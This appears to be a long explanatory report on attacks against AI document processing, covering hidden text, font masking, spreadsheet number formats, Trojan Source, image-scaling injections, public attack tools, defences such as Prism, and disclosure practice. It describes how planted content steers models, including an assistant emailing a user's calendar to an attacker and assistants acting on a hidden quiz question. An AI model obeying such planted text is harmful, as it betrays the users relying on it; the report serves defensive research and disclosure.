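# Publishing attacks on AI document processing: dual-use risk, disclosure and staged release

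## How a document reaches a language model and what can be published about it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now read documents for people. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of the US workers who use chatbots on the job had used them to summarise information from documents. The model usually receives a converted version of the file, and the conversion can add or lose material without changing the page a person sees on screen. Security researchers have studied this kind of mismatch since at least 2017.

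Findings about attacks on AI document processing are dual use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use them. If a paper explains how a contract can read one way to a lawyer and another way to a chatbot, a vendor can use the explanation to repair its product, and a fraudster can use it to attempt the attack. Anyone who makes such a finding therefore has to decide how much of it to disclose, when, and to whom.

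### One file, two readers

When someone opens a supplier's contract as a PDF, finds nothing odd and uploads it to a chatbot for a summary, two pieces of software process the file separately. The PDF viewer follows the file's drawing instructions to display a page. The ingestion stack turns the uploaded file into what the model receives. It may include a parser, a converter, optical character recognition (OCR, which recovers letters from a picture of a page), filters, and a chunker that cuts long text into pieces. Most stacks rely on an extractor, a program that recovers text from a PDF or Office file. The user sees the viewer's page but ordinarily never sees the extractor's text.

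*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains why the text displayed from a PDF can differ from the text extracted from it. The file places character codes on the page. The viewer uses each code to look up a shape in the font, while the extractor uses it to look up a letter in a different table. If that table is missing, the extractor relies on other clues. ISO 32000, the standard that defines PDF, does not require the shape and the letter to match. Extraction libraries also resolve unclear cases differently, so one file can yield several texts.

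Some stacks instead turn each page into an image and read it with OCR or an image-reading model. The model then works from the same pixels a person sees, which excludes most hidden text. This also costs more. Li puts the price of extracting text from Office documents at roughly a hundredth of the price of rendering them and reading the images.

The large vendors combine text extraction with page images. According to OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs*, the company's programming interface (API) sends the model both text and page images from a PDF, but only text from a Word or PowerPoint file. For a spreadsheet, it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. Anthropic's *PDF support* also describes sending page images with extracted text. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Google reads PDFs by vision, adds the embedded text for its Gemini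 3 models, and treats other file types as plain text. When a model receives both, the extracted text can still contain content that differs from the page image. Liu and Ming catalogued 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its page, and each of the seven commercial services they tested let through at least 12.

White text on a white page is the simplest case. The viewer draws the letters in white, as the file directs, so the reader sees a blank space. The extractor returns the letters because it collects text and ignores colour. Neither program has a bug. The separate text path exists for accessibility, search and copy-and-paste, according to Liu and Ming, and nobody writing the PDF standard had language models in mind. Word files behave in much the same way. Håkon Måløy, who disclosed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in July 2026, said that Word drops colour and font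 size before it sends text to the model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). The trick is much older than chatbots, since website owners hid white text from visitors 25 years ago to climb the search rankings, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

An extraction divergence is a difference between what a person sees in a rendered document and what the extractor passes to the model. Most are harmless, but they start to matter when somebody acts on the model's answer.

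### A false reading and a planted instruction

The first harm is a false reading. The model competently does what the user asked, but from a text that differs from the page. Liu and Ming define this formally. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and X(D) the set of claims that an extractor passes on. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the answer to the user's question. The extraction is *sound* if X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is *complete* if X(D) omits nothing from V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. White text that asserts a certificate the supplier does not hold breaks soundness. Li's Office examples include a spreadsheet total that displays as $1,000 but reaches the model as 1,000,000, and a manual whose pressure limit disappears because the extractor skips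 the footer.

None of this requires an instruction to the model. Li showed that the error came from the extracted text by keeping the model and the question fixed and changing only that text. Across four scenarios, with ten trials each, three current models gave the attacker's answer every time from the faulty extraction and the correct answer every time from a clean one. Some deployed products avoided the error, mostly those that went back to the raw file or checked a rendered page.

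The second harm, indirect prompt injection, does require an instruction, which an attacker places in outside content, such as a document, to steer a model that reads it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and described several delivery routes: a web page that a search retrieves, an email that an assistant processes, and a passage that a user copies and pastes without reading closely. The payload is the content that the attacker wants the model to read or obey, and the mechanism is how that content is delivered. In the white-text case, the words are the payload and the colour is the mechanism.

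The attack works because the user's request and the document's contents both reach the model as text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that training or filtering can remove this weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it writes that current mitigations try to impose the distinction between instruction and data "on a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a system that an outsider can persuade to misuse its authority. One of its examples, reported by The Record, is a CV with a hidden line that a screening system could treat as an instruction about the application.

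The damage from an attack depends on what the model is allowed to do. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint regard a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and an agent that can send emails or make payments as a serious target. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned archived copies of the public web and measured a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure does not show how many injections there were, and because it covers web pages, it is weak evidence about uploaded contracts or invoices. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

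The two harms, prompt injection and extraction divergence, can occur together or separately. An instruction in plain black type is a prompt injection even though the extracted text matches the page. If a total is extracted incorrectly, the text diverges from the page but contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for commands won't detect the error.

Some cases fit neither description well. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions, a hidden sixth, and several hidden instructions addressed to an AI. Neither assistant visibly complied with the instructions, but both solved the sixth question and remarked that it was missing from the printed page. Text from someone other than the user had added to their task, although nobody had told them to disregard the user. Howard ran each assistant only once per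 version of the quiz, so the results show that this behaviour can happen but not how often.

### Who tests these systems

Vendors are best placed to check how a document reaches the model, because they can log the exact text their stack passes to it and compare that text with the rendered page. But they may lack a description of the attack's mechanism precise enough to reproduce it, and sample files to test again whenever the stack changes.

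A firm that deploys a language model, such as a bank that uses one to process invoices, may have a lot of control over how documents reach the model or very little. If its developers built the pipeline, they chose the extractor and can read its output. Their choice matters because different extractors can return different text from the same file. Liu and Ming tested seven PDF loaders that work with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such applications, and could tell all seven apart by the text they returned from two test files. A firm that bought a finished product cannot read the extractor's output, and needs to learn whether the product is affected and how to check it safely.

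Outside researchers see the least of how a document reaches the model. Li notes that the chat assistants' extraction pipelines are undocumented and that vendors can change them without notice. Li also had to test each assistant by hand through its website, which kept the number of test documents small. Results from one way of accessing a product may not hold for another. Liu and Ming found that a vendor's API and its web chat could expose different flaws. They also found that one web chat resisted every test at 80 pages but failed most of them at 120, with no sign to the user that anything had changed.

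Researchers use canaries to study document processing they cannot inspect directly. A canary is a test file with a unique, meaningless marker that shows whether a particular mechanism reaches the extracted text. If the chatbot can repeat a marker that appears nowhere on the visible page, the extractor passed it on. Liu and Ming made four canary pages that together distinguished all 16 processing paths in their laboratory panel. They claim less for live products, where extra clean-up steps can blur the results so that they indicate a type of behaviour rather than a specific piece of software.

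An attacker can upload the same four pages. According to Li, some attacks, including reordering, work more reliably when the attacker can predict how the target extracts text, and a canary lets the attacker make that prediction. So even a file with no harmful content has some dual use.

### What there is to publish

A researcher with a finding of this kind can publish several things about it separately. The table lists them from least to most directly usable.

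| What the researcher publishes | What a tester gains | What an attacker still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| That a class of flaw exists | A reason to look | Mechanism, target, file and payload |
| How the mechanism works | Enough to write new tests | Target, file and payload |
| Which products are affected | A list of systems to fix or avoid | File and payload |
| Canary files | A ready, harmless test | Payload, and the skill to adapt the file |
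| A file generator | Tests in bulk, on realistic documents | Payload |
| A working payload | Confirmation of the full harm | A victim |

A proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, may fall in several of these rows. A researcher can build one with a synthetic payload, which is harmless, made-up content used in place of a real attacker's. This proves the mechanism without giving readers a ready-made attack.

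The order is only a rough guide. For white text, publishing the second row reveals everything except the payload, and withholding a generator protects nobody, because anyone with a word processor can change the colour of a sentence. For flaws in a font's internal tables, a generator saves an attacker real work. Payloads also go out of date quickly. Microsoft's first response to Måløy blocked the wording of his original prompt, and after a second mitigation he got the full attack working again with modified instructions. Keeping a payload secret may therefore protect users less than it appears to, and a published payload may soon be useless as a test.

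In 2023, Greshake and colleagues published every kind of material listed in the table. They put their demonstrations in a public code repository and printed every attack prompt in the paper's appendix, aiming to foster research and contribute to an open framework for security assessment. Måløy described his mechanism and named the product but withheld the complete payload.

Detectors and defences belong beside this table because defenders can run them. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a hidden-prompt detector that raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers (about 0.092%) from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. That rate does not account for missed prompts. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found no genuine ones, so either the authors had removed the prompts or the tool missed some. Liu and Ming's scanner looks for suspicious file structures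 and ignores wording. Li's defence, Prism, reconstructs the page as a person would see it and gives the model that text.

Li found hidden text in 7% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary Word documents, so detection tools can't block every file that contains hidden text without also blocking innocent ones. If anyone can download a detector, an attacker can also test a file against it and adjust the file until it passes.

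### Release practices

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. Liu and Ming took the first step by reporting their findings to all seven vendors before submitting their paper. Their reports used synthetic PDFs and suggested mitigations.

In class-level disclosure, the researcher describes what kind of attack works and why, but withholds the working payload. Måløy's report, published 144 days after he notified Microsoft, is an example. In staged release, the parts of a work that are more open to misuse come out later or go to fewer people. A researcher might publish the mechanism and a detector immediately, give canaries to vendors on request, and withhold the generator for six months. Researchers can use these practices in any combination.

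Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being responsible for the flaw, and responsibility for extraction divergence is hard to assign. The PDF standard permits the difference, the maintainers of an extractor made a defensible choice within that standard, a vendor adopted the extractor, and a firm gave the product to its staff. Liu and Ming decline to hold any single vendor or component responsible, and they warn that even if individual extractors are patched, new ones that follow the standard equally well could reintroduce the ambiguity. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone may therefore never end, so the researcher has to choose a publication date on other grounds.

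## Masked PDFs and Trojan Source: two earlier disclosures

Before chatbots began to summarise documents, researchers had published two attacks that used text which people and programs read differently. In 2017 a team at the University of South Florida showed that a PDF's fonts could hide its visible content from online services. In 2021 two researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a programmer could approve one program while the computer ran another. Both flaws came from widely adopted standards, so no single organisation could remove them.

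### Fonts that mask a document

*PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes a technique called content masking, which uses fonts embedded in the PDF to display the code for one letter as the shape of another. Unlike white text, a masked passage leaves no suspicious blank space, because every letter on the page is visible.

People also tend to trust PDFs. In their conference talk, Markwood and colleagues noted that common office tools cannot edit a PDF, so readers feel that nobody has tampered with it.

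The team attacked three kinds of service that processed documents automatically. The same four researchers later patented the work, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto*, summarise what each attack achieved:

- Academic conferences use software to assign submitted papers to reviewers. Masked text let an author steer a paper to a reviewer who was in on the scheme.
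- Plagiarism detectors give each document a similarity score. The researchers could aim for a small score, which looks more natural than none at all.
- Search engines indexed the masked text and returned the document for those keywords, although the page showed something else. Spam or illegal material could reach users this way without the search engine noticing it.

Markwood and colleagues published a defence with the attacks. The services avoided OCR because of the processing it requires, so the team offered a check that needs less. A later patent by Liu, Lu and colleagues, *Content masking attacks against information-based services*, explains how it works. The software takes a character code from the file, draws that character with the file's own font, reads the drawing with OCR and compares the result with the code. A long document may use fewer than a hundred different characters, so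 this can take much less work than running OCR on every page. But the check only finds letters whose shapes don't match their codes, so it would miss white text, which has the right shapes and is hidden only by its colour.

Font masking still worked nine years later, this time against language models. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested it on six platforms in *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs*. Most of the systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that used OCR resisted the attack. For security-sensitive work, they recommend rendering the page and reading the image, which is similar to the approach the services in 2017 had avoided because of its cost. Liu and Ming cite PDF Mirage and extend the idea in their catalogue, which includes 14 mechanisms with no close match in earlier attacks on language models.

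Chatbots that accept PDFs did not exist in 2017, so no private report could have reached their makers. The engineers who built them years later could have learned of the flaw from the published paper, but only if they found it and saw that it applied to their products. When a flaw is in a file format, some of the people who need to know about it may not have started building their products by the time the embargo ends.

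### Code that displays in the wrong order

The Cambridge attack concerned source code, the text programmers write and a compiler turns into a working program. *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, describes how the attack exploits Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in most of the world's writing systems. Unicode includes invisible control characters that set the direction of a stretch of text, so that a document can mix English, which runs from left to right, with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. A code editor follows these characters and may display a line in a different order from the one in the file, while a compiler reads the line in its stored order.

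Most programming languages reject stray control characters but allow them in comments, which the compiler skips, and in strings, which are quoted text. An attacker can place the characters there to make part of a comment look like working code, or the reverse. This is difficult because the displayed line must also be valid code, or a reviewer would notice. Boucher and Anderson compared the result to an anagram, which rearranges one program into another.

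In one Trojan Source demonstration, a Python program appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. But a command that looks like part of a comment ends the function early, so the balance stays at 100. In another, a check meant to stop anyone who isn't an administrator sits inside a comment and never runs.

Human review is the main safeguard against sabotage of this kind, and the attack defeats it. Open-source projects accept code from strangers, and many other products reuse that code. The control characters also survive copying and pasting, so a programmer could unknowingly bring them in from a web forum.

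Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, had any defence, and it blocked only some direction characters. The researchers repeated their experiments with a Chinese and an Israeli text standard in place of Unicode and got the same results. Replacing Unicode would not have helped, because any standard that lets left-to-right and right-to-left text share a line needs some way to change the display order.

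### The 99-day embargo

Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) analyses the disclosure as a natural experiment, since one flaw had reached many organisations at the same time. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), gives the dates and payments.

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson had the idea for Trojan Source on 26 June 2021. Between 25 July and 4 August they sent a two-page summary, with suggested mitigations, to 13 companies and open-source organisations. They published the paper on 1 November, 99 days after the first report.

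The researchers had more trouble getting reports read than delivering them. Five of the 13 recipients used HackerOne or Bugcrowd, commercial platforms that sort incoming reports for their clients. The platforms often replied within hours, but they closed many of the reports as harmless. According to Boucher, they work from a list of familiar flaws that each client has agreed to consider, and this flaw was new. He usually got past them by asking for a full-time employee of the client to look at the report. Some companies with their own reporting systems also stalled, so the researchers contacted employees they already knew. Companies acted most on reports that named specific products at risk.

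By September, the researchers had spent weeks of full-time work answering the 13 recipients. On 9 September they asked for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-backed body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures. It accepted the case the same day and opened a private message board where vendors could talk to each other.

The published accounts differ on the total number of recipients. Boucher's thesis gives 19, including vendors that CERT/CC added. The *Trojan Source* paper says the researchers contacted 19 and CERT/CC added three more. All 19 in the paper's count confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch.

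Eleven of the 19 organisations had bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Five of the eleven paid between $525 and $5,000 each, $11,232 in total, and two of those had at first refused. Companies paid more often than nonprofit projects, but a correlation of 0.46 across 19 organisations is weak evidence of a general pattern.

Open-source projects needed a different approach because some discuss every problem in public. GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, advertised no confidential way to report a flaw. The researchers found that companies such as Red Hat, which sell Linux systems and employ many open-source contributors, could help reach such projects and prepare patches in private. On 18 October, 14 days before publication, they also told a closed mailing list that then included the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows embargoes of up to 14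 days.

An embargo also depends on every recipient keeping quiet. GitHub, the largest host of public source code, searched its records for the researchers, who found that recipients of the confidential report had publicly experimented with the technique before the release in two cases. Boucher and Anderson mention no harm from this, but a determined observer could have learned of the attack early. Adding recipients therefore raises the risk of early exposure, even though it brings in more people who can fix the flaw.

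### Who patched, and what publication changed

The *Trojan Source* paper, in the version that appeared at a security conference in 2023, records these responses:

| Product or body | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | A warning banner, with the control characters made visible |
| Bitbucket and GitLab, two other code hosts | Control characters made visible |
| Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor | Control characters and lookalike letters highlighted by default |
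| Emacs, an open-source editor | Suspicious uses highlighted |
| Rust compiler | An error when the characters appear directly in code |
| GCC compiler | A warning, on by default |
| LLVM, a compiler project | A check in a separate code-inspection tool, but none in the compiler, for performance reasons |
| Java | No change; the team considered it a problem for editors |
| Unicode | A proposed working group |

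Some fixes were not ready by the deadline. On the day of publication, The Record's *New Trojan Source attack impacts compilers for most programming languages* reported that the Rust team had issued a security update and that others would follow within days. About half of the compiler maintainers the researchers had contacted were working on a patch or had promised one. Boucher and Anderson wrote that the rest were "dragging their feet", and advised organisations to add their own checks in the meantime.

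The researchers released the paper with a website and working examples that anyone could download. Soon one reader suggested a variant that uses a different invisible character to keep a comment open, and another pointed out that some languages allow direction characters in variable names. The researchers also found an older public discussion among Go developers that described something close to one of their techniques but had not led to a patch. So part of the attack was already public, and the coordinated campaign achieved more than the earlier discussion had.

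Which part of the campaign persuaded the vendors is hard to tell, because they all faced the same deadline and publicity. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) did have a comparison group. Its researchers found weaknesses such as exposed databases and missing protection against forged email at 129 organisations, and in March 2026 they sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, organisations had fixed about half of the serious findings, and those that had received a report did no better than the rest. The faults were in each organisation's own systems, and the researchers named nobody publicly, so the result may not apply to software vendors. It suggests that a single private email can achieve very little, and that the fixed deadline and repeated follow-up may have mattered more in the Cambridge case.

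Even the replies the Cambridge researchers received were better than many researchers get. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data leaking through links in text messages, lists 132 domains whose operators never answered a report and 27 that the study's researchers could not reach. One provider said it had mistaken their report for a scam because it received so many fake bug reports. The Cambridge researchers were writing to the makers of well-known software tools, most of whom had a formal channel for reports.

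### A flaw with many owners

Software flaws normally receive an identifier, called a CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Several of the recipients were authorised to issue one, but none did. Boucher finds it understandable that a firm would not want its brand attached to an industry-wide flaw. The researchers instead asked MITRE, which runs the identifier system. It issued two CVEs the same day and recorded them against the Unicode specification.

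That settled what to call the flaw, but people still disagreed about who should fix it. Compiler developers argued that their job was to compile code and that separate tools should inspect it for problems. The researchers replied that compilers already warn about other well-known hazards, and that a compiler warning would protect the most people. Java's developers said the problem should be handled in editors. At the time of the 2023 paper, none of the language specifications had changed.

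One advantage of divided responsibility was that each fix protected some users without depending on the others. A reviewer who reads code on GitHub sees the warning banner whatever the compiler does, and a GCC user gets a warning even if the editor shows nothing. The researchers could therefore publish on a fixed date with useful protection in place, although the underlying flaw remained.

The disadvantage was the amount of coordination required. Boucher cites an analysis by Kiran Sridhar and colleagues of 434,000 emails sent through CERT/CC, which found that flaws affecting more vendors need more communication and that flaws further up the supply chain take longer to coordinate. Bounties can also discourage cooperation, because companies typically pay none for a flaw that reaches them through CERT/CC. A researcher who wants to be paid therefore has a reason to tell the paying companies first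 and leave them out of the shared discussion. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog, calls this misalignment of incentives potentially dangerous. Free software maintainers, who have no bounty to offer, could be the last to hear about a flaw.

### From compilers to language models

Trojan Source grew out of earlier work in which Boucher and other colleagues used invisible and lookalike characters to attack software that processes human language. In one example, a translation system changed an account number displayed as 1234 to 4321. The researchers reported these attacks to four suppliers of large AI language-processing systems.

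The AI suppliers did less than the makers of programming tools. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that by the time the researchers gave a talk on the two disclosures, most of the affected development teams had acted, some after prodding, but only Google had done so among the four AI suppliers. Microsoft later began work on a fix. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: data scientists may have different habits from programmers, retraining and testing a large model costs more than patching a compiler, and the press took less interest. Four suppliers are too few to show which of these reasons mattered. The attack also remained useful, and Boucher's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode* describes a later version that targeted Google Search and Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.

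In software security, researchers who fully disclose a flaw are expected to include the code, but *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of papers on attacks against language-processing systems effectively provided none. According to the survey, defenders without the code have to rebuild the attack before they can test against it, which may give an attacker time to act first.

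The Trojan Source fixes also relied on conditions that AI document processing lacks. An editor or compiler can look for a short list of characters that ordinary code hardly ever contains. GitHub searched more than a billion changes to public code from 2021 for suspicious uses of these characters and found 7,444, or fewer than one in 130,000. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, many probably produced by faulty programming tools. Programmers can tolerate a warning this rare, even if it is usually wrong. A similar warning would appear on about one in 14 of the ordinary Word files in Li's sample, and people would probably learn to dismiss it. A masked PDF font may contain no unusual characters for such a check to find.

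Programmers can also check a fix themselves by opening a test file in the new version of an editor and seeing whether the hidden characters show up. A company can search its own code without waiting for any vendor. Chatbot users can't see the extracted text, so they must trust a vendor's announced fix or test it with canaries.

AI coding assistants combine the two problems. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which studies the security of these tools, still lists Trojan Source as a threat to them. An assistant may ask a person to approve a command before running it, and direction characters can make the command on the screen differ from the one the computer will run. The approval step then has the same weakness as the code review that Boucher and Anderson defeated in 2021.

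## Attacks published with a defence or with an attack tool

Boucher and Anderson published working examples of the Trojan Source attack with advice on how to block it. In research on AI document processing, Li pairs attacks on Office files with a defence called Prism. Other groups have released programs that generate attack files, some with a scanner for finding such files and one with no defence.

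### A total of $1,000 that reaches the model as 1,000,000

Li's main example is a budget spreadsheet. The cell for the total stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display amounts in thousands, a common Excel feature, so a person who opens the file sees $1,000. An honest budget would normally have a heading such as "in thousands". Without that heading, the reader has no reason to doubt the $1,000.

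An extractor that ignores the format passes 1,000,000 to the model. Li tested seven spreadsheet extractors on a cell like this. Six returned the stored number, and only Apache Tika/POI, an open-source toolkit, applied the format.

Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's answer. For example, a manager might approve a budget that shows a total of a thousand dollars on screen, and a colleague might later ask a chatbot for the total, get an answer of a million, and release the funds. Anyone who compared the two figures would notice the problem at once.

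Some obvious checks don't help. Comparing the extracted number with the cell's contents finds a match, because the extractor copied the cell correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the total with the sum of the line items, but the figures agreed because the extractor had returned the line items unscaled too. The format itself doesn't make a file suspicious either, since 7% of the 917 real spreadsheets Li sampled displayed a value materially different from the stored one.

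### Five attacks that contain no instruction

Li looked for similar mismatches in ten widely used extractors. Li first analysed the code of the underlying libraries and listed the parts of an Office file that they could read, then placed canaries in those parts and searched each extractor's output for them.

Li found 31 channels, or places in a file where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, extractors included text that the person doesn't see, and in the other 12 they missed text that the person does see. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text, while Word extractors mostly dropped it. Li used Office's default view as the standard, so the 19 include speaker notes, which anyone can open and which appeared in 71% of the presentations sampled. Many of these differences are harmless in ordinary use.

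Li built five attacks from these findings, none of which gives the model an instruction.

| Attack | What the person sees | What the model receives | Success in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden text | A report with no security certificate | The same report with a false claim to one | 65% |
| Split word | A transfer marked "authorized" | A transfer marked "unauthorized" | 61% |
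| Missing text | A pump manual with a pressure limit in the footer | The manual without the limit | 58% |
| Changed order | The contractor indemnifies the client | The client indemnifies the contractor | 50% |

The changed-order attack uses a slide whose text boxes appear in one order on screen and another in the extracted text. Office's file standard sets no reading order for text boxes, so the order depends on the extractor. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the text of Li's test slide in a different order from the one on screen.

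Li ran the attacks on eight systems as vendors offered them in October 2026: four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents, which can run commands and open files themselves. An attack counted as a success if the system adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy, which happened in 64% of 400 trials.

That total makes the test look broader than it was, because Li used only a few documents for each attack and repeated each combination of attack and system ten times. The 64% therefore measures how these files performed, and a different set could give a very different figure. Li also used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade the chat assistants' answers, including Claude's.

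The differences between systems are more informative than the average. The attacks worked in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant but 24% on Claude Code, and in 100% on Google's Gemini but 22% on Google's coding agent, Antigravity. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the Office files and looked through the parts, while the two coding agents with high failure rates relied on standard extraction. Even so, Claude Code was fooled by the number format every time, and Antigravity never found the pressure limit in the footer.

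Li saw the same pattern in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. All five attacks worked every time with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered from extracted text alone. None worked with Grok 4.6, which also used an image of the page.

### How Prism rebuilds the page

Prism relies on the Office standard, which determines most of what a person sees. The file records whether text is hidden, which footer belongs to the page and how to display a number, so a program can work these out without rendering the document. For the budget, Prism reads the stored 1,000,000, looks up the cell's format, applies the standard's rules and gives the model 1,000. It drops white text on a white page but keeps white text on a coloured background. It also restores the footer with the pressure limit.

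Some features of a document, such as the position of a floating text box, depend on the program that displays it. For these, Prism renders the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and an image-reading model transcribes each version. If the transcriptions agree, Prism passes on the text in that order. Otherwise it flags the passage as ambiguous.

Drawing every document would be slow, because each one takes about 12 seconds, compared with half a millisecond to read the file. It could also introduce new errors, since one of the two drawing programs misreads the number format in Li's budget example.

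A firm can replace its extractor with Prism, or keep the extractor and have Prism compare the extractor's output with the reconstructed page. Li recommends the comparison for coding agents because they choose their own tools for reading files.

Prism corrected all five original attacks. Li then made 28 more files, seven for each attack except the changed-order attack, with different values, wording and hiding places. Prism recovered the visible content of all 28. Three current models gave the attacker's answer all 84 times when they worked from ordinarily extracted text, and never from Prism's text. This is good evidence that Prism doesn't depend on a payload's wording, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Li wrote both the files and the defence, and Prism already had rules for these mechanisms.

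In a separate test for false alarms, Prism's comparison flagged 5 of 193 benign files, or 2.6%. Several of the five contained real divergences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. The files came from the test collection of Apache POI, a software library, and a bank's documents may look quite different.

Prism also has known gaps. Its fast reader does not yet cover text in PowerPoint files, although these account for 10 of the 19 channels that expose unseen text. Almost every presentation needs the slow drawing step anyway. Text too small to read got past the fast reader, and Li has not yet tested whether the drawing step would catch it.

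### A defence without a program to run

Li's paper has no ethics section, doesn't say whether Li told the vendors before publication, and doesn't link to any code. It mentions an artifact that records the version of each extractor, but doesn't say where readers can get it. Li may have contacted the vendors without recording it in the paper, in which case other researchers can't learn from the disclosure.

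The paper therefore leaves defenders with more work than attackers. Anyone who knows Excel can display a number in thousands, and Li prints the file structure behind the changed-order slide. A developer who wants Prism has to write it from the description and a standard of more than 5,000 pages.

Some of Li's measurements are immediately useful, at least to firms that build their own pipelines. These firms can see which extractors apply number formats and switch to one that does. Switching involves a trade-off, though, because Tika/POI, which applies the formats, also returned text from four places in spreadsheets that a person doesn't see.

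### Four public attack tools

Security teams often attack their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Several groups have released tools for red-teaming with documents and images.

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security research and consulting firm Trail of Bits announced Anamorpher, which makes images that reveal a hidden message when software shrinks them. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues studied attacks on document collections that chatbots search in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (2025). Luca Pajola, a co-author, hosts their code as the *PhantomText Toolkit*. The PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit, which Liu and Ming examined, hides prompts in PDFs and also scans PDFs for hidden prompts. MalDoc, which Shekhar, Bordoloi and colleagues present in *MALDOC*, alters a PDF so that an AI agent mishandles it.

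Anyone can obtain all four.

| Tool | What the developers released | Notice to vendors | Defence | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anamorpher | An image generator with a graphical interface | The post mentions none | Design advice, but no detector | Letting users explore and generate such images |
| PhantomText | A file generator, under a licence that allows reuse | The abstract and toolkit page mention none | A scanner and a file cleaner | Managing and securing document content |
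| PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit | A file generator | Liu and Ming mention none | A scanner | Use by both attack and defence teams, in Liu and Ming's description |
| MalDoc | Code, a video and a demonstration website | The paper mentions none | None | Defensive research and testing before deployment |

### Images that change when software shrinks them

AI products often shrink a large image before the model receives it. Shrinking replaces each block of pixels with a single pixel, and the calculation may weight some pixels in the block more than others. By altering the most heavily weighted pixels, an attacker can make an image that looks harmless at full size but shows text when shrunk.

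In the main demonstration, Trail of Bits gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The assistant didn't ask for permission because the researchers had connected it to the automation service Zapier with settings that approved every action in advance. They also got image-scaling attacks to work through five other routes, including Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI product Genspark.

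According to a summary of the news report *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, Google did not class the attack as a security vulnerability because it required users to override Google's safe default settings. Trail of Bits had used the default settings for the Zapier connection. The firm's library lists the post as a disclosure concerning Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark, but does not give the date when the firm told the companies.

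Researchers already knew about image-scaling attacks on AI, as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out, but Anamorpher saves an attacker a lot of work. Software libraries shrink images in different ways, and the attack image has to suit the method that the target uses. Trail of Bits identified each product's method with test patterns, much as other researchers use canaries to identify an extractor. According to the abstract of its 2025 talk at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, the audience would learn how to do this. Once the user knows the method, Anamorpher calculates an image to match.

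Vendors don't need Anamorpher, the attack generator, to apply the recommended fixes. Trail of Bits advises them to limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid shrinking images. If they must shrink an image, they should show the user the version that the model will receive. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. Anamorpher is more useful to a firm with its own pipeline, because the firm can add its own shrinking method and test whether the attack works.

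The attack also complicates the advice to render document pages as images, because if software shrinks a page first, the model may receive a different image from the one a person would see. Trail of Bits tested uploaded images, so its results don't establish that the attack works through a PDF.

### A generator with an incomplete scanner

Castagnaro and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. One poisoned file in a shared collection can affect many people's answers. Castagnaro and colleagues automated 19 techniques for adding unseen text to Word, web and PDF files or garbling the existing text. They tested these on five data loaders, the components that extract text for a RAG system, and report success in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The attacks also worked on complete products, including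 Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

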